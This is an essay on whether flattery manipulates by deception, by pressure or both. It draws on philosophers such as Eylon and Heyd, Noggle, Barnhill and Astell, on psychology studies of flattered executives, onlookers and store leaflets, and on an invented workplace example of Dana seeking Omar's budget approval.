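# Flattery and ingratiation as manipulation: deception, pressure or both

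## What is flattery, and what does it mean to manipulate by trickery or by pressure?

Flattery is praise given to win the favour of the person who hears it. Moralists have written about it since antiquity, mostly to condemn it. Plato, in the *Gorgias*, classed it with cosmetics and pastry cooking, practices that aim at pleasure under the pretence of doing good. Aristotle described the flatterer as someone who carries friendliness too far for his own advantage. Modern moral philosophers largely dropped the subject. Eylon and Heyd (2008), in *Flattery*, attribute this neglect to theories centred on rights, harm and welfare, which treat flattery as just another kind of deception. Meanwhile, social psychologists began to study it as a technique of influence. Philosophers who study manipulation also discuss flattery, because it looks like a clear case of manipulation but fits the usual accounts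 of manipulation badly.

### Compliments, ingratiation and flattery

A compliment is a favourable remark made to someone about them or their work, whatever the motive. In *Too Naïve to Lead*, a set of studies of how onlookers judge leaders who reward flatterers, Rogers, Sezer and Klein (2023) accept that compliments can be purely prosocial. They reserve the word "flattery" for kind words that a speaker uses to gain liking and favourable treatment.

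Flattery is one form of ingratiation, which covers all the tactics people use to make themselves liked in order to influence someone. Psychological research on ingratiation stems largely from Edward Jones, whose 1964 book *Ingratiation* defined it as social behaviour "designed to increase the attractiveness of the actor to the target". *The Construction and Maintenance of Social Self-Presentation in Ingratiation Encounters* (Tulips, 1977), a doctoral thesis that builds on Jones's work, explains that Jones himself thought this definition too broad, because most people want to be liked most of the time and nobody calls all of that ingratiation. To mark the difference, Jones drew on the sociologist Erving Goffman, who held that two people in conversation share an unspoken contract to protect each other's face. The ingratiator behaves like a party to this contract, but he aims to leave the conversation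 in a better position and benefit from it later. The three main tactics Jones listed were paying compliments, agreeing with the other person's opinions, and presenting oneself in an attractive light.

Whether any of these is ingratiation depends on the motive. In the encyclopedia entry *Ingratiation*, Vonk gives the example of helping a friend study for an exam, which is ingratiation if the helper wants to borrow the friend's car afterwards and ordinary helpfulness otherwise. The ingratiator need not say anything false or even have a conscious plan, and Vonk thinks people often ingratiate themselves without noticing. Jones used the term "autistic conspiracy" for cases where one person wants something, the other enjoys the praise, and neither has much reason to look at the exchange critically.

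Eylon and Heyd define flattery more strictly. On their analysis, a flatterer typically praises another person's qualities or record excessively in order to make that person view the flatterer favourably. The excess can lie in the content or the setting. Listing a speaker's degrees and awards is appropriate before a public lecture, but at a private dinner party it is flattery, even if every item is true. In *Mary Astell on Flattery and Self-Esteem*, Blank (2015) calls this perhaps the most sophisticated contemporary analysis of the vices of flattery, and reads exaggerated praise and true but misplaced praise as two ways of relying on the truth without respecting it.

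Eylon and Heyd also distinguish two kinds of flatterer, who sit at opposite ends of a spectrum. The "manipulative" flatterer acts coolly and wants a specific benefit, such as a promotion or a higher grade. The "obsequious" flatterer wants attention and appreciation from someone of higher standing, and partly means what he says. Disputes about manipulation mostly concern flatterers nearer the manipulative end.

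Eylon and Heyd argue that flattery is deceptive by definition, and they reach this view by comparing it with bribery. A briber normally states his terms openly and offers something of real value, whereas a flatterer has to hide his terms, because flattery works only if the listener takes it for an honest compliment. They consider the compliment counterfeit even when the praise is true. Drawing on the philosopher Timothy Williamson's idea that a person should assert only what he knows, they suggest that compliments come with a similar rule against ulterior motives. Someone who praises for gain would have kept silent had there been nothing to gain, and might just as well have said something false if that had been more useful. His praise therefore gives the listener no knowledge, even if it is accurate. They conclude that flattery "is to compliments as lying is to assertions". The argument assumes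 a flatterer who cares only about what works, but some people with a motive for praising would still refuse to say anything untrue.

The same analysis implies that false praise is not always flattery. Someone who admires an ugly jumper to spare the knitter's feelings says something untrue but wants no favour, and Eylon and Heyd would call that tact or politeness.

The psychologists do not make deceit part of the definition. Rogers and colleagues define flattery as compliments and praise, "whether accurate or not", that aim to evoke liking for personal gain. Wittig, in the short philosophical essay *Some Notes on Flattery*, likewise holds that flattery can be deceptive or genuine and is distinguished by its aim to please. Wittig advises anyone who receives praise to worry less about whether the speaker means it and to ask, "Why do you say that?" Both sides of the disagreement over deceit accept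 that a true remark can be flattery, and both consider the speaker's purpose. They differ over whether praising someone for gain is already a way of deceiving them. A neutral definition is that flattery is praise used to win the favour of the person praised, which leaves open whether it must also be false or insincere.

### Trickery and pressure

Manipulation is influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion and that people usually find objectionable. Rational persuasion works by giving reasons, while coercion works by threats or other incentives so strong that nobody could reasonably expect a person to resist them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) begins with a man named Irving, who has failed to argue a woman named Tonya into doing what he wants and is unwilling to force her. He could still exaggerate the advantages, make her feel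 guilty, nag her, or let her know that he will sulk, and all of these could reasonably count as manipulation. But some influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion is innocent. A candidate who wears a good suit to an interview hopes to make an impression that one day's clothes do little to justify, yet it would be odd to accuse him of manipulating anyone. An account of manipulation therefore has to say what else the objectionable cases have in common.

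On one account, manipulators trick people. Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, calls this the most influential account, and its classic statement is Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996). Noggle describes a manipulator as someone who adjusts another person's three psychological levers: belief, desire and emotion. Ideally, a person's beliefs are true and she attends to the relevant ones, her desires follow what she believes she has most reason to do, and her emotions fit the facts and draw her attention to what is important. To manipulate someone is to try to move one or more of these levers away from the ideal. Noggle's recurring example is Iago in Shakespeare's *Othello*. Iago uses insinuation and a misplaced handkerchief to convince Othello that his faithful wife has betrayed him, and Othello kills her. Othello's belief is false, and the jealousy that rests on it doesn't fit the facts.

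Noggle adds that the relevant ideals are the ones the manipulator himself accepts for his victim. He intends a parallel with lying. A person who asserts what he disbelieves is lying even if the statement turns out to be true, and a person who tries to make someone fall short of those ideals is manipulating even if the ideals are mistaken. So no technique is manipulative in itself. A speaker who vividly describes starving children so that a listener will give their suffering the weight the speaker thinks it deserves is using moral persuasion. If she thought the pity out of place and used the same words to stir it up, she would be manipulating the listener.

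The rival answer is that manipulators apply pressure by making refusal unpleasant or awkward, without going so far as to coerce. Faden and Beauchamp gave an early statement of this view in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), a book on medical ethics written with Nancy King. They describe a patient who is not convinced that he should take a drug, but whose doctor has made it clear that a refusal would be upsetting. The patient could refuse without overwhelming difficulty, but it would be awkward, and he takes the drug to have a better relationship with the doctor. Nagging is a more everyday example. A teenager who nags a parent for a new phone doesn't deceive the parent, who knows exactly what the teenager wants. But each refusal brings more nagging, and the parent eventually buys the phone to get some peace.

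As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, most defenders of the pressure account hold only that some manipulation consists of pressure. Faden and Beauchamp, for example, have separate headings for the manipulation of a person's options, the manipulation of information, and psychological manipulation. The trickery account is more ambitious, so open tactics such as nagging are a bigger problem for it than Iago's trickery is for the pressure account.

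Some conduct can be described as either trickery or pressure. Noggle imagines a couple, Hansel and Gretel, who take turns choosing a restaurant. It is Gretel's turn, and Hansel sulks. Noggle treats this as leading Gretel astray, because Hansel plays on her sympathy so that she will give his wishes more weight than they deserve that evening. But sulking also makes it unpleasant for Gretel to insist on her choice, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes the threat to sulk as "emotional blackmail", one of its standard examples of pressure. Whether Hansel has tricked Gretel or worn her down depends on what goes on in her mind when she gives in, so an onlooker who saw only the sulking and the outcome could not tell which he had done.

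### Why flattery is hard to sort

The first of Irving's tactics in the entry is to "Charm Tonya into wanting to please Irving by doing X". The entry later lists charm offensives with peer pressure, nagging and emotional blackmail as tactics that do not seem to involve trickery, and describes it as doubtful that they work by giving anyone a faulty mental state. Charm is broader than flattery, since a person can charm with jokes or attention, but praise is one obvious way to do it. If Irving tells Tonya something true and pleasant about herself, and she warms to him and does what he asks because she would like to please him, it is not obvious what mistake she has made.

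Eylon and Heyd reply that she has misread why he spoke, and would not have warmed to him if she had understood. If they are right, flattery is a form of trickery after all, and it may give a person a false belief about her own merits, about what the speaker thinks of her, or about the speaker's motive.

The pressure account has trouble with flattery for a different reason. Unlike nagging, praise is pleasant, and the flatterer threatens no penalty and seems to be giving something away. The discomfort of refusing arises only when a request follows. Rogers and colleagues cite earlier research on why leaders then find it hard to say no. Compliments can leave people feeling indebted, so they look for a way to repay them. Refusing a direct request for help is also uncomfortable in itself, and the person who refuses may worry about looking uncaring. That discomfort does not seem to depend on having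 believed the compliment.

This last point is hard to reconcile with Eylon and Heyd's view that flattery succeeds only while the listener is at least partly unaware of what is going on. They acknowledge that people can see through a compliment and still feel flattered, but they explain such cases as derived from ordinary flattery. The listener enjoys being thought worth flattering, or detects some honest admiration in the compliment. Neither explanation covers a listener who gets no pleasure from the praise and gives way because refusing would be embarrassing. Some philosophers have responded to cases like these by looking for a single account that covers both trickery and pressure.

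### Dana and Omar

Three versions of one example can separate these elements. Dana works for Omar, who has just given a talk, and she needs him to approve her budget. She praises the talk and immediately makes her request. The quality of the talk has no bearing on whether the budget is sound. As is typical, the praise goes from the person with less power to the person with more. Vonk observes that onlookers recognise this kind of ingratiation very easily, while the recipient tends to be less suspicious.

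In case A the talk was poor. Dana knows it was poor and tells Omar that it was superb. He believes her.

In case B, the talk was good. Dana thinks so, and she doesn't exaggerate her praise. But she speaks only because she wants her budget approved, and would otherwise have gone back to her desk without saying anything.

In case C, Dana's praise of Omar's talk is inflated, and he knows it. But she has just been very nice to him and is standing there waiting for an answer, so he finds it awkward to refuse her.

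## Does flattery manipulate by creating false beliefs?

If flattery is a form of trickery, it should leave something faulty in the listener's mind, most obviously a false belief. One compliment can create false beliefs about merit (how good the listener or his work is), regard (how highly the speaker thinks of him) and motive (why the speaker is praising him).

In case A, where Dana tells Omar that his poor talk was superb and then asks him to approve her budget, Omar has three false beliefs: that the talk was superb, that Dana admired it, and that she came over because she wanted to say so. He could have been wrong about some of these and not others. If the talk had been excellent but Dana had slept through it, he would be right about its quality and wrong about her opinion. He would be right about her opinion but wrong about the talk if Dana were a hopeless judge of talks and had loved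 this one. In case B the talk was good and Dana thinks so, so Omar can be wrong only about her motive.

It is less clear which of these errors leads Omar to approve the budget. The quality of the talk has nothing to do with the budget, so overrating it gives him no reason to approve, though it might make him cheerful and careless. His belief about Dana's regard seems more important. If he learned that she had privately called the talk dreadful, his goodwill towards her would probably disappear, even if he still thought the talk was superb. His mistake about her motive stops him from discounting her praise. His false belief about the talk's merit may do little more than make the compliment credible, since he would wonder why anyone was praising the talk if he knew it was poor.

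That belief can still do harm later. Omar may give the same talk again next month.

### Counterfeit praise

Eylon and Heyd think motive matters most. They hold that a compliment given for gain is counterfeit and works only if the listener believes it is honest. They trace the idea to Plato's *Gorgias*, in which Socrates treats oratory as a kind of flattery. He pairs respectable crafts with imitations: pastry cooking passes for medicine, cosmetics for gymnastics and sophistry for legislation. A doctor knows something about what is good for the patient, while a pastry cook lacks that knowledge and guesses at what will give pleasure. Plato warns that people easily confuse the imitation with the real thing, and so end up with a substitute for something they need.

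People need compliments to be honest opinions. An honest colleague's praise would help Omar decide whether to give the talk again, and that colleague would usually also have told him if it had gone badly. Eylon and Heyd think a flatterer imitates this whole relationship, and that flattery appeals partly because it promises a friend whose compliments and criticisms are both worth having. Omar's mistake about Dana's regard is therefore bigger than a mistake about one talk, because he thinks he has an ally.

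Eylon and Heyd do not conclude that flattered people are fools. The opinions of competent people are worth caring about, so someone who escaped flattery by ignoring all praise would also have a defect. Ideally, a person cares about praise and can tell whether it is honest. But a flatterer who avoids exaggeration and keeps quiet about what he wants may be impossible to detect, and then only an over-suspicious listener is safe. Eylon and Heyd infer that trusting people are especially vulnerable, along with the vain and those desperate for love.

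They also hold the listener partly responsible. Following Thomas Hobbes, who wrote about the pleasure people take in an enhanced image of themselves, they argue that everyone tends to suppress information that would cast doubt on an admirer's sincerity. They point out that people feel angry or stupid when they discover they have fallen for a fraud, but embarrassed and ashamed when they discover they have fallen for flattery. Their example is King Lear, who should know better than to believe his daughters' declarations of love, and perhaps does. Iago had to work hard to make Othello believe something he dreaded, but a flatterer often needs only one sentence because the listener wants to believe it.

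The counterfeit argument shows that a flatterer has something to hide, but not quite that the listener has a false belief about it. Omar may never ask himself why Dana is praising him, in which case he has no opinion about her motive. Eylon and Heyd could reply that he takes her sincerity for granted. That seems true of most conversations, but calling it a "belief" uses the word loosely. It may be better to say that Omar has failed to pay attention to something relevant, which Noggle's version of the trickery account can accommodate.

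### Misplaced pride

For Noggle, a true belief can still fall short of the ideal if it draws attention away from what is relevant. Emotions can also go wrong without any false belief. In one of his examples, Mary has to cancel a picnic she planned with her friends Peter and Paul. Paul dislikes Mary and tries to make Peter angry with her, though the cancellation calls for sadness at most. Paul is manipulating Peter even though Peter knows exactly what happened. In another example, Jill's employer may be about to lay people off. Her partner Jack reminds her of this while they are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays, because he can bully her more easily when she is anxious. The danger to her job is real but irrelevant to that decision.

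A flatterer could do the same with pleasant feelings. Suppose Omar's talk was good and he knows exactly how good. Dana's praise might still leave him so pleased with himself that he reads her budget inattentively and misses a doubtful figure. If Dana wanted his pride to count for more in that decision than she thinks it should, she has manipulated him on Noggle's account, even if all his beliefs are true.

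Barnhill gives a fictional example of manipulation by flattery in *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, a workshop draft that revises Noggle's account. She took the idea from a journalist's report of what Colin Powell, then US Secretary of State, thought of President George W. Bush. In the example, Bush is unsure about several policies, including the invasion of Iraq. Vice President Dick Cheney tells him that he is the kind of man who makes tough decisions that others lack the courage to make. Bush is insecure and needs to think of himself as a tough guy, so he approves the policies. In a companion case, the adviser Karl Rove tells Bush that decisions that look tough will get him re-elected, and Bush approves the same policies for that reason. Barnhill considers only Cheney a manipulator. Rove appeals to a bad reason, but he does so by giving information and advice that serve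 Bush's interests.

Cheney's compliment may be true, since the Bush of the story may well be willing to make unpopular decisions. The trouble is that Cheney has tied the compliment to the policies, so Bush can't reject them without giving up a flattering picture of himself. Dana's praise of Omar's talk isn't tied to her budget, so he could reject the budget and still think he is a superb speaker.

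Barnhill ends up defining manipulation, roughly, as making someone succumb to a weakness, a trait that tends to lead a person away from the ideals and against her own interests. She suggests that manipulative flattery plays on vanity, gullibility and perhaps insecurity. Gullibility concerns belief, but vanity and insecurity need not. Unlike Noggle, she doesn't count lying alone as manipulation. On her view, case A is manipulative because Dana uses a false statement about the talk to play on Omar's vanity, and the false statement alone would not be enough.

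She also denies that manipulation has to be covert. In one of her cases, a father makes his daughter feel so guilty about a trip to Brazil that she cancels it, even though she may fully understand what he is doing. If flattery can work like a guilt trip, it may manipulate a listener who recognizes it as flattery.

The wider view therefore covers more cases than a view limited to false beliefs, but it is harder to apply. Anyone can check Omar's opinion of his talk against a recording, but there is no similar way to check how proud he should be, and Noggle admits that reasonable people often disagree about which emotion a situation calls for. He resolves this by using the manipulator's own standards. The result is slightly odd here, because if Dana sincerely thought that pride was a good frame of mind for approving budgets, she would not be manipulating Omar by making him feel proud.

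### Where the self-image comes from

Mary Astell, an English philosopher who discussed men's flattery of women in essays published between 1694 and 1700, thought that flatterers often help to create the vanity they exploit. As Blank reconstructs her argument, women overrate themselves in what Astell called "smaller Matters", such as fashion and the power to attract men, and underrate their virtue and their capacity for serious thought. The same person can therefore be vain about some qualities and have low self-esteem about others.

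Astell thought men had helped give women this picture of themselves. Men had set the standards through the education they allowed girls and through constant compliments on the wrong things. In her account, a flatterer praising a woman thinks, "We who make the Idols, are the greater Deities." He believes that she is weak enough to be deceived and that he deserves any credit, for being eloquent about someone so unremarkable.

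Blank calls this "definitional flattery" and suggests that it could occur outside relations between men and women. His example is a boss who compliments an employee on a way of working that the boss knows will exhaust him. The employee does work that way, and the boss may be delighted with him, so the employee could be right about both his merit and the boss's regard for him. But he is mistaken in thinking that this is a good way for him to work. A belief about merit has two parts, one about whether a person meets a standard and one about whether the standard is worth meeting. A flatterer can mislead someone about the second while telling the truth about the first. The example also counts against Eylon and Heyd's claim that superiors do not normally flatter subordinates.

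The same thing could happen to Omar over a longer period. Suppose his staff have spent years admiring how quickly he makes decisions. He now prides himself on it, and when Dana mentions his decisiveness, he signs her budget without reading it. Her remark is true, and everyone who praised him earlier may have been sincere. Checking her remark for falsehoods would not reveal the problem, because the earlier praise had already made him susceptible to such remarks.

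Astell's point makes flattery look more like trickery, but it also makes it harder to say who is doing the tricking. When a whole society holds a mistaken standard, many of the people who pay compliments by that standard believe in it too. A suitor who sincerely believes that beauty is a woman's finest quality isn't trying to lead the woman he compliments away from what he considers ideal, so on Noggle's account he isn't manipulating her. Blank avoids this difficulty by stipulating that the boss knows better. Astell's imaginary flatterer isn't sincere either, because he privately despises the woman he praises. But a woman could get the same harmful self-image from sincere admirers.

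### Do flattered people believe it?

One way psychologists have studied this question is to compare people who receive praise with people who watch someone else receive it. Vonk argued in 2002 that recipients interpret flattery in a self-serving way. Rogers and colleagues summarise the finding as follows: recipients want to believe good things about themselves and so judge the flatterer favourably, whereas onlookers get no such benefit and more readily suspect a selfish motive. This explanation attributes the difference to what each group wants to believe, since both can hear the same words.

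In *Set up for a Fall*, a study of American chief executives, Park, Westphal and Stern (2011) draw on persuasion research to explain how flattery might create false beliefs. They suggest that people examine a message less critically when it reflects well on them, and search their memories for anything that supports it. Omar, told his talk was superb, would remember the man in the second row who kept nodding. People are also less critical of a message they have already heard from someone else, so each flatterer makes the next one more believable.

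Park and colleagues then tested whether flattered executives have an inflated view of themselves. In January 2001 they sent surveys to the chief executives of 1,350 randomly chosen public companies with sales above $100 million, and the final analysis included 451 of those who replied. They also surveyed directors and senior managers who dealt with these executives, and 3,135 responded. The directors and managers reported how often in the past year they had, for example, complimented the executive in a way that slightly exaggerated his or her insight on a strategic issue. The average was 3.64 times. Both they and the executives rated the executive's strategic judgement and leadership against those of other chief executives, on a scale from "well below average" to "perhaps the best". The researchers measured overconfidence by subtracting the directors' and managers' average rating from the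 executive's own.

Executives who received more flattery were more overconfident. The simple correlation was 0.24, so differences in flattery account for about 6% of the differences in overconfidence. The relationship remained significant after the researchers allowed for company size, performance, press coverage and many other factors. The amount of flattery was almost unrelated to how highly colleagues rated the executives' job performance. Executives who received a lot of flattery heard about problems from their colleagues as often as the others did, but the overconfident ones were less likely to change strategy when their companies did badly. The researchers estimate that in poorly performing companies, an increase of one standard deviation in flattery eventually raised the executive's chance of dismissal by 64%.

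This is the best evidence here that flattery produces false beliefs about merit, but it has weaknesses. The survey could not show that flattery caused overconfidence, because conceited executives may attract flatterers. Park and colleagues checked for this by controlling for earlier overconfidence in the 313 executives who had answered the relevant questions two years running, and the results held. Their measure of flattery also combines praise with agreement, so it can't separate the effect of compliments from the effect of people pretending to share an executive's opinions. Finally, they judged the accuracy of executives' self-images against the opinions of colleagues, who may be wrong about who is a good strategist.

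The flattery in the study was often subtle. One manager, interviewed beforehand, had congratulated a chief executive on leading his company through a difficult period. Industry conditions were improving at the time and might have explained most of the recovery, the manager said, "but I didn't mention that". The manager may have said nothing false, but the executive would probably have overestimated his own part in the recovery as a result.

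Rogers and colleagues studied what onlookers believe about the person who is flattered. They ran seven main studies and six supplementary ones with 4,612 people in total. In one, 181 academics read about a doctoral student who flatters a senior professor at a conference and then asks for help getting a job. Some read that the professor agreed, and others that he refused. On a seven-point scale of naivety, the professor scored 2.44 when he agreed and 1.91 when he refused. Readers also found him less competent but warmer when he agreed.

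In a laboratory experiment, 164 people prepared a short presentation in competition for a $10 bonus. Each saw a chat transcript in which a supposed competitor praised the experimenter's clear explanations and intelligence, then asked her for tips. People who saw the experimenter give the tips rated her as more naive than did those who saw her refuse (2.69 against 1.89), and were less willing to take part in another of her studies.

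Onlookers in these studies reason much as Eylon and Heyd do. They see flattery followed by a favour and conclude that the leader didn't recognise the flatterer's motive. That conclusion may be wrong. Rogers and colleagues acknowledge that a leader could understand the motive and grant the favour anyway. Their pilot survey of 105 professionals in Singapore suggests that employees often think the leader does understand. Of the 72 who had seen a colleague flatter their boss, 39% thought the boss was unaware that the compliments were a bid for favourable treatment, while the majority thought the boss knew.

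Onlookers are not always suspicious of flattery, either. In *Captatio Benevolentiae*, Cavazza and Guidetti asked 63 Italian students to read a speech by an invented candidate in a student election. In some versions, he said he had always valued the students of the department he was addressing, which was either the reader's own or another one. Readers liked him best when he praised their own department, but those who saw him praise the other department were no more suspicious of him than those who read a speech with no praise. In a second experiment, with more participants and with farmers as the other audience, flattery improved the candidate's standing with onlookers as well as with the people he praised, perhaps because onlookers thought that a man who speaks well of others must be nice.

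When onlookers react coldly to flattery, they haven't necessarily detected insincerity. In *Observing flattery*, the marketing researchers Chan and Sengupta consider people who see someone else receive a compliment that appears sincere. In an example from their university (HKUST, 2016), a shopper overhears a salesperson admire another customer's fashion sense after the purchase, when there is no longer a sale to win. The onlooker may approve of the compliment on reflection, but she also spontaneously compares herself with the customer, and her feelings are mixed. The gap between recipients and onlookers therefore doesn't prove that the onlookers are right, because they sometimes have a reason to resent the praise, just as recipients have a reason to believe it.

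### Flattery that is seen through

If flattery succeeds only when the listener thinks it is honest, it should fail once he sees through it, and it often does. Cavazza and Guidetti cite several studies in which customers who suspected a salesperson's motive were less persuaded by a compliment, or were even put off by it. But flattery sometimes works even on people who see through it, which is the main objection to the view that it works by creating false beliefs.

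In Shakespeare's *Julius Caesar*, the conspirator Decius has to make sure that Caesar comes to the Capitol on the day of the assassination. Caesar is proud of being on his guard against flatterers, so Decius tells Caesar that he hates flatterers, and Caesar agrees, "being then most flattered". Eylon and Heyd call this second-order flattery, because Decius praises Caesar's ability to resist praise. The scene is good evidence that being wary of flattery in general is no protection, but it is still a case of ordinary deception, because Caesar is wrong about his own resistance to flattery and about why Decius is complimenting him on it.

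A better example is an earlier paper by Chan and Sengupta, *Insincere Flattery Actually Works* (2010), in which participants read a leaflet for a new department store that complimented their fashion sense. According to Scientific American's *Flattery Will Get You Far*, they overwhelmingly recognised this as flattery intended to sell clothes. Nobody could have thought that the store knew how they dressed. The researchers wanted to know whether an automatic favourable reaction to the store (the implicit attitude) might survive alongside the sceptical opinion that people gave when they stopped to think (the explicit attitude).

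A summary from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, HKUST (2010), describes three of the experiments. In one, participants who had only five seconds to answer each question about the leaflet and the store gave far more favourable answers than those who had unlimited time. In another, participants chose between coupons for the flattering store and for a store whose leaflet contained no flattery. Of those who chose immediately, 54% took the flattering store's coupon, compared with 80% of those who returned to choose three days later. In a third, participants learned that the store had drawbacks, such as high prices and a limited range. Their considered opinion of it fell, but their automatic one stayed as favourable as before.

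The effect seems to come from a wish to feel good about oneself. People were less susceptible to the leaflet if they had first written about one of their own good qualities, and more susceptible if they had first written about something they wanted to change in themselves.

The participants were responding to a fictional store, not making real purchases as ordinary shoppers, and one of the studies had only 55 participants, all students, as another HKUST account notes. A coupon also matters much less than a budget. Still, the results are awkward for Eylon and Heyd, because the readers knew why the store was complimenting them and the store had no opinion of them to be mistaken about. The only false belief the flattery could still have created is one about the readers' own merit. But a reader who dismisses the store's motives might still think she has good taste, and she may be right.

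The experiments are weaker evidence than they might seem that flattery works on people while they are seeing through it. It had little apparent effect on people who chose a coupon immediately, since 54% is close to an even split. It had a large effect three days later, when the considered opinion would have been harder to recall. The people who answered in five seconds had no time to correct their first reaction, and they also rated the store as more sincere, so they may have been briefly taken in. A cautious reading is that seeing through flattery takes some effort and that the protection wears off. But in the third experiment, the automatic attitude survived even while people were revising their considered one downwards, which suggests that flattery can work even while people see through it. The abstract, as given in the American Marketing Association's *Even Phony Flattery Helps Close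 Deals*, likewise describes the two attitudes as existing side by side.

Noggle's version of the trickery account can count flattery as manipulation even when it creates no false belief. By the readers' own standards, an empty compliment is no reason to prefer a store, so a preference that comes from one is a faulty attitude, whatever they believe. The store manipulated them if it set out to produce that preference and knew that it had done nothing to deserve it.

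Eylon and Heyd instead treat such cases as "parasitic" on ordinary flattery. Either the listener detects some honest admiration in the compliment or, as George Bernard Shaw remarked, "What really flatters a man is that you think him worth flattering." A powerful man may know that a courtier doesn't mean the praise and still be pleased, because the flattery shows how much the courtier depends on him.

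Shaw's remark is true of a lot of people, but it doesn't help the argument much. The powerful man in the example correctly concludes from the flattery that he is important and that the courtier needs him. If this pleases him, and he grants a favour as a result, the flattery has worked through a true belief. Eylon and Heyd even say that the flatterer is the one who is mistaken, because he thinks his words have touched the man.

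The word "parasitic" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the practice of flattery depends on the existence of honest praise, or that each act of flattery succeeds only if the listener takes it as honest. The first claim is plausible, since insincere praise might please nobody in a world where no one had ever received honest praise. But the second doesn't follow from it. A collector can knowingly buy a forged painting because he likes how it looks. His pleasure depends on the existence of the original, but no one has deceived him. Similarly, all flattery may depend on honest praise without every instance being a deception. Eylon and Heyd hold the second, stronger claim, so they need more than the first to support it.

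Neither of their explanations fits the leaflet very well. A store that prints the same compliment for everyone has not singled out any reader as worth flattering, and there was no honest admiration in the compliment to detect. They could fall back on their milder claim that the listener must be partly unaware of what is going on. The readers knew what the store was trying to do, but they probably didn't know that it was working. Caesar also thought himself immune to flattery, but Decius gave him that idea, or at least encouraged it, while the leaflet's readers came up with it themselves.

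## Does flattery manipulate by creating warmth and a sense of debt?

In case C, Omar sees through Dana's praise but still finds it awkward to turn down her budget. But "awkward" is vague. The flattery counts as pressure only if refusing has some downside for Omar and the praise is at least part of the reason.

Praise could make it harder for him to refuse in three ways. It could make him feel that he owes Dana something for her kindness, so that he would feel ungrateful if he refused. It could create warmth, and if he has come to like her, disappointing her will hurt him. It could also give him something to lose, since Dana has just told him how highly she thinks of him and may think less of him if he refuses.

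A person can have any one of these reasons without the others. People sometimes feel indebted to someone they dislike, or are fond of a friend they owe nothing. Different things would also relieve each one. Omar could settle a debt by doing Dana some other favour, but that wouldn't make it easier to disappoint someone he likes. If he cared only about her opinion of him, he could let the finance department reject the budget and keep quiet about his part in the decision.

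None of these pressures fits case C perfectly. Omar knows that Dana admires the talk less than she claims, so he has less of her good opinion to lose than if he believed her. He may also think that exaggerated praise deserves no gratitude, though he might still like her. Some of his discomfort would be there without the praise, because refusing people to their faces is unpleasant. The pressure account depends on how much the praise adds to that discomfort.

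### Compliments as gifts

Social science has a standard account of how kindness creates debts. Goei (2003), in *The Path from Favors to Compliance*, a doctoral dissertation on why people repay favours, traces it to a 1960 article by the sociologist Alvin Gouldner. Gouldner described a universal norm of reciprocity, under which people should help, and not injure, those who have helped them. Someone who receives a favour recognises the norm and feels an unpleasant obligation until he repays the favour. If his benefactor then asks for something, agreeing is a convenient way to get rid of the feeling.

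The gift need not be large or welcome. In *The Science of Persuasion*, Cialdini (2001) reports that about 18% of the fundraising letters sent by the charity Disabled American Veterans brought in a donation. The figure rose to 35% when the charity enclosed free personalised address labels, which nobody had asked for.

Kirchler and Palan (2017), in *Immaterial and monetary gifts in economic transactions*, call private compliments "immaterial gifts" and distinguish them from certificates and thank-you cards, which people can save or show to others. Morton, Mikolajczak and Luminet (2020), in *New perspectives on the praise literature*, apply Gouldner's norm of reciprocity to compliments. They suggest that a person who receives a compliment considers whether the speaker is manipulating him and whether he is now in the speaker's debt. He may return the compliment just to clear the debt, particularly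 if it came from a rival. They also cite a list of twelve ways in which people respond to compliments, one of which is to treat the compliment as a request. Their model is meant to guide future research, so it gives a reason to look for feelings of debt but doesn't show that compliments produce them.

Eylon and Heyd's comparison of flattery with bribery raises a doubt about what a compliment is worth as a gift. They see a bribe, unlike flattery, as an open deal made in real currency. Genuine gold coins keep their value whatever the briber wants, but a compliment loses its value as a compliment once the speaker uses it to win favour.

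Case C falls somewhere between the two. Dana praises Omar and immediately makes her request, and he understands what she is doing, so her terms are nearly as open as a briber's. But he also knows that the praise is insincere. An official who discovered that his bribe was painted lead instead of gold would hardly feel bound to keep his side of the deal. If Omar feels that he owes Dana something, either he is wrong about what he owes, or the praise had some value apart from the opinion it expressed. The second is quite possible, because Dana took the trouble to come over and be pleasant, and people appreciate that even from someone whose opinions they discount.

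A compliment is also harder to refuse than a bribe. An official can turn down a bribe before any money changes hands, but Omar has received the compliment as soon as he hears it. He can protest that the talk wasn't his best, but he can't give the praise back. Flattery therefore seems well suited to creating unwanted debts, if people do feel indebted for compliments.

Eylon and Heyd would not accept this as an excuse for Omar. They point out that Israeli law punishes taking a bribe twice as severely as offering one. They argue that the flattered person bears more of the responsibility if they are more powerful than the flatterer and under less pressure.

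If a compliment does create a debt, the obvious way to repay it is with another compliment. Omar could tell Dana that her spreadsheet is beautifully laid out and still refuse the money. *The surprising power of giving a compliment back*, from the W. P. Carey School of Business, describes four recent experiments by Zhou, Samper and Daniels on this kind of exchange. They compared people who responded to a compliment with "thank you" and people who returned it. Returned compliments generally built more rapport, even though they seemed less sincere. In one experiment, participants imagined complimenting someone's jacket at a party. They felt more rapport if they imagined knowing nobody else there than if they imagined having many close friends present. But a returned compliment did not help when honesty would have been more useful, such as when the other person had a stain on his shirt.

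Daniels thinks people value the returned compliment as an attempt to keep the conversation going, which suggests friendliness more than a sense of debt. The results don't rule out a debt, though, because someone who gives a compliment may feel owed one and be pleased to get it. The experiments were about praise, but they measured rapport and customers' satisfaction, not whether anyone gave in to a request.

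### Experiments with favours

Most attempts to separate liking from obligation have used favours. In the best known, Dennis Regan's 1971 experiment, a stranger gave participants an unexpected soft drink and later made a written request. Regan varied the favour and how likeable the stranger was. Receiving the favour increased compliance, with a correlation of 0.43 among 77 participants. Regan measured how much participants liked the stranger but not how obliged they felt. He reasoned that if liking did not explain the extra compliance, obligation must.

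Goei objects that other things could explain it, including gratitude and a good mood, and notes that Regan's sample was small. In *The Effect of a Favor on Public and Private Compliance*, Whatley, Webster and colleagues (1999) used a similar favour with about twice as many people, and Goei reports that the correlation was only 0.19.

Gratitude is easily confused with obligation. Goei treats obligation as an uncomfortable thought that an exchange is out of balance, and gratitude as a pleasant feeling towards someone who has been kind. He summarises obligation as "I have to" and gratitude as "I want to", so only obligation seems to put a person under pressure.

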